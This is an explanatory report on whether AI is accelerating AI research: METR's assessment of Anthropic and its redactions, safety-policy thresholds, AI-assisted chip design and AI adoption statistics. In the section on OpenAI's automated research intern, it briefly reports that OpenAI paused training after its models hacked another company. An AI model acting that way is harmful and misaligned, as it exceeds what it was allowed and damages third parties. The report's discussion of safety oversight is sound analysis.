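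Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the information it received, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team often, collected data and did some of the analysis, so METR depended partly on the company to understand the information.

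The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement that progress became "around twice" as fast also draws on interviews and on data it could not publish. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

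Part of this acceleration happened in models the public can't use. The Indian Express reports that METR's data included three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 times with its Claude Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it added the newer models.

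### How firm the doubling is

The confidence interval covers only the scatter of scores around the trend. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, the lowest of which would mean hardly any acceleration.

The estimated speedup also depends on where the break is placed. Anthropic fitted its index in spring 2026, when it had just finished Claude Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose by a factor of 1.9, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, the next model in that line, it rose by a factor of 4.3, from 15.7 to 67.4. Very few models came after either date, so one strong model could change the slope a great deal. By October, METR had several more models to work with.

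When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4 times. It offers two possible explanations and does not claim to know which is right. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its own index suggests, which would make the recent rise look too large and support the lower figure. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so a comparison across companies would understate its progress, which would support the higher figure.

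In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration may be confined to the kind of work in the index, "well-specified tasks" that a program or a language model can grade. Progress may have sped up less on "messy" tasks, whose goals are harder to define, and much paid work is messy in this sense. METR also thinks progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

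METR doesn't seem to have set out to find this result. According to thezvi, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### How much of it AI caused

A company can improve its models faster for many reasons, such as more chips, better staff or a lucky discovery. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this number is very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

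The guess rests partly on ruling out the most obvious rival explanation, since METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It also rests on what staff told METR, though their estimates are much higher than the measured acceleration. In informal Slack polls, people using the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because making one person faster does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

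Tadepalli, whose model of research tasks found efficiency to be the weaker part of the loop, objects that growth in R&D compute explains much of the gain. R&D compute includes experiments, so the finding on training compute doesn't dispose of the objection. Tadepalli borrows a simple formula for research effort:

research effort = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Research effort here is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes AI's contribution as well as that of human researchers. This is the constant-elasticity formula with the elasticity of substitution, σ, set to 1. Doubling research effort takes about 3.5 times as much labour (2^(1/0.55)) if compute stays the same, but only twice as much if compute also doubles, because the exponents add up to 1.

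| Labour, compared with before | Research effort if compute is unchanged | Research effort if compute doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 times | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3.5 times | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 12 times | 3.9 | 5.4 |

If labour and compute both doubled, labour would account for 55% of the gain, measured in doublings, and compute for 45%. Even if AI supplied all the extra labour, its share of the gain would be well below METR's 80%. For AI alone to make research 1.8 times as fast, which is roughly what METR's guess implies, it would have to multiply labour by 2.9. Compute would then need to grow only about 1.3-fold to make research twice as fast overall.

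This objection is weaker than it looks, because compute was also growing before October 2025, and a laboratory needs steady growth in research effort just to maintain its pace. If R&D compute kept growing at its usual rate, that would help maintain the old pace but would not explain a faster one. Tadepalli's argument therefore holds only if R&D compute has grown faster than before. METR's finding rules this out for training compute, but not for compute used in experiments.

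AI is also hard to separate from compute. An AI agent that writes code all night counts as labour in this formula, but it runs on chips that the company could have used for experiments. If Anthropic moved chips from one use to the other and research sped up, one could reasonably credit the gain to either AI or compute.

### Autonomy and bottlenecks

People still run the research at Anthropic, where staff told METR that AI speeds up R&D mainly by assisting them and that fully autonomous contributions matter less. Their account fits the tests with open-ended research questions, where agents did the engineering well but made poor decisions about what to study. However, METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon become more important.

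METR found no evidence of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data. That goes against the models in which a shortage of experimental compute soon stops the feedback loop, but it doesn't refute them, because a company still far from the limit might see no sign of it for a year or more. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and has little confidence in its latest view.

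Unfortunately, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the evidence outsiders would most need to judge whether the acceleration can continue.

### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its general conclusions freely, disclose that material had been removed, and say which conclusions depended on it.

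So the public has to rely on METR's judgement, and the hidden evidence might not settle the matter even if Anthropic released it. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the doubling was the view of most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

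Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the day of publication in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to determine precisely. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show competitors how to go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy.

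McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but it leaves a company deciding, shortly before it sells shares, which evidence about itself the public may see. A second arrangement gives METR more freedom. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk staff. They can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic can redact some information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built.

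### What Anthropic said in its risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic publishes risk reports under it. One of the risks is that AI could speed up AI research so much that safety work falls behind. The policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", so it matters whether the speedup is above or below twofold.

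METR (2026) first reviewed the company's February 2026 report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion on this risk. The report cited a survey of how staff used AI, which METR thought was weak evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at judging their own speed. METR also thought the report did not address the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all the research itself. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied heavily on evidence that readers couldn't see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

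The August report was more open about the speedup. According to Benzinga (2026), the report said AI had made research at Anthropic significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because models were nearing the maximum score on its most concrete tests.

METR also read a private version of that report, which was less reassuring than the public one. According to Brinsa, its central estimate of the speedup was just below two, and Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered an overall speedup above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Calling that "not yet a factor of 2" is accurate, but most readers would take it to mean something much smaller. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research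 group says* reports that METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already, though she did not present this as METR's official view.

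### What the companies measure themselves

Companies publish figures about other things, most often code, more than they publish rates of progress. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. A share like this can't show how much faster anyone works. Engineers could reach 80% by letting AI type what they would have typed themselves, without finishing any more work, or by having it produce a lot of extra code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Redwood Research questions such claims in an earlier post and in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. In the earlier post, it guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

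The amount of code is a slightly better measure, but Anthropic itself says that the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Suppose coding makes up a third of a researcher's work, and the different kinds of work combine as labour and compute do in Tadepalli's formula. Eight times as much code of the same quality then makes the researcher 8^(1/3), or 2, times as productive. With compute unchanged, research effort rises to only about 1.5 times its previous level. Kwa, whose more careful estimate of the productivity gain is above two, calculates that researchers would need to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the company's overall R&D, which matches Tadepalli's formula.

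Reported productivity gains from AI are often hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that staff using Claude Mythos Preview felt about four times as productive. Redwood Research points out that, taken literally, this would mean AI helped the company as much as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, which it considered very unlikely. The figure could instead mean that people finished some tasks four times as fast, which could easily be true without speeding up research very much.

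Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tries to measure how much of the company's research AI does, on an Epoch AI scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* defines AL4, "leads", as the level at which AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, but none had reached AL5.

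The index rose very quickly, but it has obvious weaknesses. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic compiled it from Slack and other work records, and Anthropic says its own models made the ratings. Work that leaves few written records, such as a conversation about which project to drop, could easily be missing. Anthropic calls the index a prototype and argues that other companies could build the same measure from their own records and have a third party check it.

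Even a perfect index of this kind would measure who does the work, not how fast it gets done. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did 26% of the research instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Most of a doubling in speed would therefore have to come from work that people still lead, which is consistent with staff telling METR that AI is mainly an assistant. Anthropic also disclosed in the same post that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. That number would be more informative if Anthropic had also published how much of the agents' output was useful.

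In September 2026, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system for well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. The company hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028. The word "intern" overstates the system's reliability, since OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Such a system can still be useful to a company if failed attempts use few resources and are easy to recognise. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, notes that OpenAI's September post also described pauses in training after its models had hacked another company, so the pace of research depends on safety problems as well as on the models' ability.

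OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slower development, according to The Indian Express. Their support suggests that the people running these companies take the acceleration seriously, but it doesn't show how fast their own research is going. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic.

### What outsiders can see

Ramez Naam, who also argues that mechanically scored tests overstate AI's abilities, cites public data as evidence against any acceleration in AI progress. If AI were speeding up its own development, the best scores on public indices should rise by more points each year than the year before. Naam argues that they keep rising at about the same rate, which can still be very fast but isn't an explosion.

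thezvi, who thinks the acceleration is real, concedes part of this. Someone who looked only at released models could say that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered several explanations for that jump, including a fluke, more compute, a particular gain in agentic skills, and help from AI. A single jump fits all of them.

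The main reply to Naam, made by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, is that the acceleration is visible only when unreleased models are included. This would explain why METR and Naam disagree, but only temporarily. If Anthropic's internal models are well above the old trend, its public models should rise above it too when the company releases those models or their successors. A company could delay this by holding back its best systems. If that doesn't happen and public scores are still on the old trend by late 2027, Naam will have been right about the pace of useful progress, and METR's index will look like a poor guide to it.

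Public data also show an earlier acceleration that AI probably did not cause. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, points out that the rate of progress on Epoch's index nearly doubled in 2024. In Popst's view, that was at least 18 months before coding agents were good enough to speed up anyone at an AI laboratory. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the doubling it found probably comes on top of the earlier one, but the earlier one still shows that the rate can double for reasons other than AI.

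Popst suggests one such reason for the recent rise too. Laboratories may be expanding compute-intensive new training methods from a very small base. For example, a method that uses 1% of a company's training compute can grow a hundredfold without the company buying more chips. Progress would be fast during that expansion, but once the method used most of the available compute, it could grow only as fast as the total, and the extra speed would disappear. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully rule this out, because a company can shift compute to a better use while the total grows at its usual rate.

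### Why a doubled pace can come from a weak loop

Even if METR is right about the doubling and about AI causing most of it, progress may not keep accelerating on its own, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain acceleration still raises the pace.

In Cunningham and colleagues' framework, a feedback loop of strength s eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1−s), as long as s is below 1 and staff and compute keep growing at their usual rates. If s is 0.5, each round of improvement is half the size of the last, and the pace eventually doubles.

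| Strength of the loop | Pace compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.23 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times corresponds to loop strengths between 0.23 and 0.67 if there was no loop before October 2025 and AI caused all of the acceleration. A weak loop in the earlier period would raise these figures a little. If the earlier strength was 0.2, doubling the pace would take a strength of 0.6 now, close to the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. At any of these strengths, all below 1, a laboratory would keep its faster pace while money and chips kept arriving and would slow down if they stopped.

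The same data also fit a loop above the threshold. Its pace would pass through 1.3, 2 and 3 times the old rate as it accelerated, so a single measurement taken along the way would look the same as one from a weak loop that had already levelled off. METR sees a significant risk of further acceleration because it found no strong diminishing returns.

Telling the two apart would require measuring the pace again over a later period, along with the growth of staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI. If the pace kept rising while those inputs grew no faster than before, the loop would be the most likely cause, though a temporary speedup on easily checked work could produce the same pattern for a year or two. Anthropic already collects most of these numbers and could publish at least their growth rates without revealing which methods produced the gains.

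## What AI has contributed to chip design, and how long chips take

AI laboratories also depend on chips, and AI already helps engineers design parts of new ones. But a chip that engineers start designing today probably won't train a model for at least two years, so any feedback loop through new hardware is slow.

### From first plan to working machine

Architects first decide how to divide a chip between arithmetic circuits, memory and the links that carry data. Logic designers describe the circuits in a language such as Verilog, much as programmers write software. Verification engineers test that description, because correcting a mistake after manufacture can take months. Physical designers then lay out the chip, deciding where every component and wire goes. Finally, they send the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out.

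The factory prints the circuits onto silicon in many layers. A packaging plant joins the processors to stacks of fast memory, and technicians install the finished chips in a data centre.

Google has published some of the best-known examples of AI helping to design chips. Its AlphaChip system arranges components on a chip, and its AlphaEvolve system improves computer code and circuit descriptions.

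| Stage | Rough time | Example of help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, logic design and verification | Most of the 18–36 months needed to design an advanced chip | AlphaEvolve simplified a circuit for a Google chip |
| Layout | Weeks or months per block of the chip | AlphaChip proposes a layout in hours |
| Manufacture | Months for the first chips | AlphaEvolve sped up a chip company's simulations of the printing process |
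| Packaging and installation | Weeks or months if the data centre is ready | AlphaEvolve improved how Google assigns work to its machines |

Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* gives a design time of 12 to 24 months for chips that use older manufacturing processes. Sequoia has invested in a company that promises faster design, so it has a reason to stress how slow the work is now.

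The wait after design is also long. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) dates the tape-out of AlphaChip's layouts for Trillium to October 2022. Trillium is the sixth generation of Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Google announced Trillium 19 months later, in May 2024, though Google staff may have used it sooner.

Suppose a chip takes 30 months from first plan to first use, and design takes 12 of them. If AI halves the design time, the cycle falls to 24 months, a fifth shorter. Even instant design would leave 18 months. If AI speeds up only the layout, and layout takes three months, the cycle can't fall below 27 months.

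Companies start on one chip generation before they finish the previous one, so a shorter cycle doesn't necessarily mean more frequent new chips. The three TPU generations in Goldie and colleagues' timeline reached tape-out about 13 months apart, although each probably took much longer to develop. But faster design does give a company more time to see how AI models are changing before it has to decide what the chip should do.

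AI could also make chip design cheaper. Sequoia Capital puts the cost of designing a chip for the advanced 3-nanometre process at $600–650 million, of which 50 to 70% is human labour. If AI halved the labour, a company would save roughly $150–230 million per design, and more companies could afford chips made for their own models.

### AlphaChip

AlphaChip treats chip layout as a game. It starts with an empty grid, places large components one at a time, and then receives a score for the finished arrangement based on wire length, how tightly the parts are packed and how crowded the wiring is. Over many attempts, it learns which placements lead to good scores, a method called reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* explains that AlphaChip first practises on blocks from earlier TPUs so that it can apply what it learns to new ones.

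Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that its AI method lays out a chip block in less than six hours and matches or beats the work of human experts, who take several weeks. Google has used the method, called AlphaChip, more widely with each generation of its TPU chips. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that AlphaChip placed 10 blocks in the TPU v5e, with wires 3.2% shorter than in the human experts' layouts, and 25 blocks in Trillium, with wires 6.2% shorter. Google also used AlphaChip for its Axion processors, and the chip company MediaTek has adapted it for its own chips.

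These are Google's own comparisons, and chip-design researchers have disputed for years whether AlphaChip is better than older methods. One of these, simulated annealing, makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. Early on, it also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre one. A 2023 conference paper by Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and others challenged Google's claim to have beaten this method.

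Goldie and colleagues, who helped create AlphaChip, replied that the critics had not tested the system properly. The critics had skipped the practice stage, used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience and half as many AI chips, and stopped some training runs too early. They had also used test chips based on older manufacturing processes. Practice makes the system much faster. On one public processor design, the system without practice needed 48 hours to come close to what it could produce in six hours with practice.

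To answer these objections, the critics, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, ran new tests and revised their 2023 paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They used the pre-trained version of AlphaChip that Google released in August 2024, doubled the recommended amount of training, ran about ten times as many programs to collect experience as before, and added designs for a 7-nanometre process. On Google's public test chip, their runs of AlphaChip scored better than Google's published reference, which suggests that they were using it correctly.

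Simulated annealing still had a better overall score than AlphaChip in six of nine tests and shorter wires in seven. AlphaChip did better in six tests on a measure of signal delays. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases. The table shows one of these designs, a four-core processor.

| Method | Wire length (AlphaChip = 100) | Power use (AlphaChip = 100) | Processor-hours |
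|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, with practice | 100 | 100 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 87 | 99 | 896 |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 70 | 97 | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 78 | 98 | Under 12 hours of human work |

(The processor-hours count each AI chip as ten ordinary processors.)

This design used an old 45-nanometre process, which Google considers unrepresentative. But simulated annealing also beat AlphaChip on Google's own 7-nanometre test chip.

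In a blind internal Google study in May 2020, which outsiders can't check, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. Goldie and colleagues say the software licences forbid a public comparison. They also argue that Google would never put worse layouts into a multibillion-dollar chip project just to support a research paper. That is a good reason to think AlphaChip's layouts are useful, but it doesn't show that a well-tuned older method would have done worse. Cheng and colleagues note that, as of November 2025, neither the data nor the code behind the original results was fully available.

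Both sides could be partly right, because AlphaChip may work well on TPU blocks that resemble the ones it was trained on and less well on unfamiliar designs. People on both sides also have commercial interests. Goldie and Mirhoseini now run a chip-design company, and Igor Markov, another prominent critic, worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Markov accused the AlphaChip team of questionable research practices. The team denies this and says that *Nature*, which published the original paper in 2021, investigated and found little to correct.

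The outcome of this dispute matters less to the feedback loop than it might seem, because making wires 6% shorter improves a chip by less than 6%. On Cheng and colleagues' three 45-nanometre designs, the layouts with the shortest wires used 9 to 30% less wire than AlphaChip's but only 1 to 4% less power. The time saved on layout is also a small part of a cycle that lasts years.

### AlphaEvolve and better code for existing chips

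AlphaEvolve works on programs instead of layouts. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to code, and an automatic test runs and scores each version. The models then propose further changes to the most promising versions. AlphaEvolve can therefore work on any problem where a computer can check the answer.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports three gains in Google's own computing. A better rule for assigning work to machines recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. A faster version of a heavily used kernel, a piece of low-level code, cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The AlphaEvolve system also found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and engineers added the simpler version to a forthcoming TPU after checking that it still gave correct results.

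The kernel became 23% faster, but the whole training run became only 1% faster because, by a rough calculation, the kernel accounted for about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve would have to find many such improvements to speed up training substantially.

These gains are valuable to a company as large as Google, but small compared with the usual pace of progress. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they improve by 1% every three or four days. If a company doubles its computing capacity each year, it adds 0.7% in about four days. This comparison covers only the improvements Google has published, and AlphaEvolve may have made many more.

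The time saved for engineers may matter more. Google DeepMind says that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. Its *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a small store of data that a computer needs to reach quickly. Similar work had taken people months. Engineers now also regularly use AlphaEvolve to help design the next TPUs.

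Better code can run on existing chips as soon as engineers have tested it. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* describes an example from March 2026. The researcher Andrej Karpathy had spent months cutting the training time of a small language model to just over two hours. He then gave the job to an AI agent, which cut it to 1 hour 48 minutes in two days, and to 1 hour 39 minutes five days later. The agent found ordinary improvements that he had missed, such as better starting values, which anyone with the same chips could use immediately.

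An improved circuit can't be used until the next chip is made. In May 2025, Google announced that AlphaEvolve had changed the design of a forthcoming TPU. In May 2026, Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, still described a circuit from AlphaEvolve as part of the next generation of chips.

### Design software and new companies

AI chip-design systems have to compete with good conventional software as well as people working by hand. For more than half a century, researchers have studied how to place large components automatically. In the four-core processor test, Cadence's commercial tool took about 20 minutes and produced the shortest wires. Goldie and colleagues object that such tools are secret and might have copied ideas from AlphaChip. Cadence has offered this tool since 2019, before Google published its method, but the tool may have changed since then.

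Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google and founded Ricursive Intelligence to apply AI to much more of the design process. VKTR reports that the company launched in December 2025 with $35 million, and quotes Goldie saying that slow chip design "is holding back the field." The following month it raised another $300 million at a $4 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026). Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, invested through its venture arm.

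Ricursive aims to cut chip design from years to weeks, according to Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*. The company had fewer than ten employees at the time. Peddie also mentions critics who say that AI has improved itself only on narrow tasks. Ricursive's funding reflects what investors expect, but a finished chip that took much less time than usual would be far stronger evidence. Even if the company succeeded completely, chips would still have to be manufactured and installed. In the earlier example, designing the chip in two weeks would cut the cycle from 30 months to about 18.5 months.

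Other companies are using AI in chip manufacturing. Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of chip printing several times faster, according to Google DeepMind. Engineers can test more ideas with faster simulations, but they still have to try the best ones on real machines.

### Better chips and more chips

AI could increase the supply of computation by improving each chip or by helping to make more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a report for Forethought, treats these as two separate feedback loops. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC (a manufacturer) and ASML (an equipment maker), so that existing factories can produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories, and mine and transport the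 materials.

The loops run at very different speeds. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the main delay in the software loop is about three months, the time it takes to train a leading model. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but would need about 12 months to make as many chips as already exist. New factories take years to build.

A new design therefore raises total computing power gradually. Suppose factories need a year to double the number of chips in use, and each chip of the new design does twice as much work as an old one. After a year of making the new chips, total computing power is three times its starting level, which is 50% more than if the factories had kept making the old design. A laboratory can benefit sooner if it gets the first new chips for its largest training runs.

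Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, chip technology second and chip production last. AI companies can observe their own programmers and collect data on how they work. Much of the knowledge about chips is held at other companies, where experts pass it on to apprentices, so it is harder to turn into training data. Hardware research also needs physical experiments, which take longer to check than code. Chip production also requires advanced robots, and robotics has improved relatively slowly.

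Forethought thinks the slower loops may be stronger partly because each doubling of hardware research has produced about five doublings of computation per dollar, a return similar to that for chip density. Davidson and colleagues expect a smaller gain from doubling only the thinking that goes into research, because the historical figure also includes growth in laboratories and equipment. Setting aside obstacles such as regulation and war, they put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 75% if AI automated both software and chip technology, and at about 90% if it also automated chip production. The growth models that link software and hardware research support the same conclusion.

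Davidson and colleagues estimate that better chip technology could eventually multiply computing power by about a million, and that expanding chip production on Earth could multiply it by about another 100,000. These are rough estimates of distant limits, and they don't show how quickly anyone could approach them.

### Memory, factories, power and money

In 2026, a company that wanted more computation needed processors, memory and electricity. AI processors use stacks of fast memory, which are made in different factories from the processors. If memory is scarce, making more processors doesn't help, and a processor with faster arithmetic may spend the time it saves waiting for data. Both kinds of factory take years to build and equip.

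Data centres also need power, cooling and a connection to the grid. Where electricity is the main limit, the most useful chip is the one that does the most work per watt, even if it costs more. Better software also gets more work out of the same electricity, and much sooner than a new chip does.

Hindustan Times calls access to compute the most important physical limit on AI's self-improvement. Each new model still uses more computation than the last, so progress depends partly on how fast companies can build data centres. METR didn't find a serious bottleneck at Anthropic, which is consistent with this limit because a company that has already ordered enough chips can avoid a shortage for a year even when the industry can't expand much faster.

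Davidson and colleagues use Nvidia's AI chip revenue, which had doubled about every 12 months in the years before their report, as a rough guide to growth in the number of chips. But revenue can grow faster than the number of chips. When factories are full, buyers may bid up the price of the same chips, and new factories take years to build no matter how much buyers pay.

Revenue from AI products helps pay for this expansion, but companies have to divide a limited supply of chips among serving customers, training and research. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, told Hindustan Times that consumer demand could slow AI research for this reason.

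Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 to serve customers and 40,000 for research and training. If demand rises by half and the company meets all of it, serving customers takes 90,000 chips and leaves only 10,000 for research and training. The company spends its extra revenue on 50,000 more chips, but they take a year to arrive, so research and training drop to 10,000 chips for that year before rising to 60,000. Companies can avoid this dip by borrowing or raising money from investors early enough, or by turning some customers away.

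### When a hardware loop could start to matter

A weak hardware loop already exists. Google's TPUs, which contain layouts by AlphaChip, are central to running Gemini. Gemini powers AlphaEvolve, which helps design new TPUs. But the published gains are small, and each round takes years.

If engineers began designing a chip in January 2027 and AI halved the design time, as in the earlier example, the chip would enter use in January 2029. In those two years, a laboratory could train eight models in a row, each taking three months. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year and the number of chips kept doubling every year, software would bring a 9-fold gain over that period and the additional chips a 4-fold gain, for a combined 36-fold increase. A new chip twice as good as one designed without AI would at most double that, and only once enough copies were in use.

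AI-designed hardware is therefore unlikely to add much to the pace of AI progress before about 2029. It could matter sooner if AI finds large improvements for chips that are already close to tape-out, or later if factories and power supplies fall behind demand. The software loop could have a large effect well before then.

The hardware loop would matter most if the software loop stalled because there was too little compute for experiments. AI could still design better chips, but further progress would have to wait for new factories, memory and power.

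## How fast AI is being adopted and what it has done to jobs

By October 2026, about a quarter of American firms used AI in some part of their business, up from about a sixth eleven months earlier. Total employment has kept growing, but employers have hired fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

### Why surveys of adoption disagree

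Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms whether they have recently used AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that the question covered AI used "in producing goods or services" until November 2025 and has since covered AI used in "any of its business functions". Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by February 2026. Most of that jump probably came from the new wording. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* had earlier called demand for AI "surprisingly flimsy" because of a dip in the old series.

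Answers since the change are comparable with each other. The consultancy Kent Applied, in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, has collected them.

| Two weeks ending | Share of US firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| 3 May 2026 | 19.5% |
| 26 July 2026 | 21.8% |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |

Adoption rose by 2.2 percentage points in the first 24 weeks and by 5.1 points in the next 22, so it sped up during 2026. The Bureau then changed the question again because an executive order had renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

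Firms have predicted their own AI use fairly well. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% of firms in early 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use matched this by the end of June. More than 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and 21.7% were using it by late June. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys up to May, 20 to 23% of firms expected to use AI within the following six months, and that the October figure was a little higher.

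If adoption kept rising by about one percentage point a month, half of American firms would use AI by the end of 2028. Electric motors took about 20 years to go from under 5% of factory power to half. But this comparison makes AI adoption look faster than it is, because a firm counts as a user even if only one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot, while the figures for motors measure the share of factory power they supplied.

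Surveys of individuals give higher numbers than the Census survey of firms. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) reports that 57% of American adults lived in a household where someone had used AI in the previous two months. Jeffrey Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) cites a survey of workers by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, in which about 41% said they used AI in November 2025. Newer Census data, covered in CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?*, put the share at about 55%. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI.

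| Who answered | What counted as use | When | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | Anyone in the household, past two months | June 2025 | 57% |
| US adults of working age | Generative AI at work every day | August 2025 | 12.6% |
| US workers | Generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US firms | Any business function, past two weeks | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| US firms, weighted by employment | Any business function, past two weeks | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
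| Executives in four countries | Firm actively uses AI | Published February 2026 | 69% |
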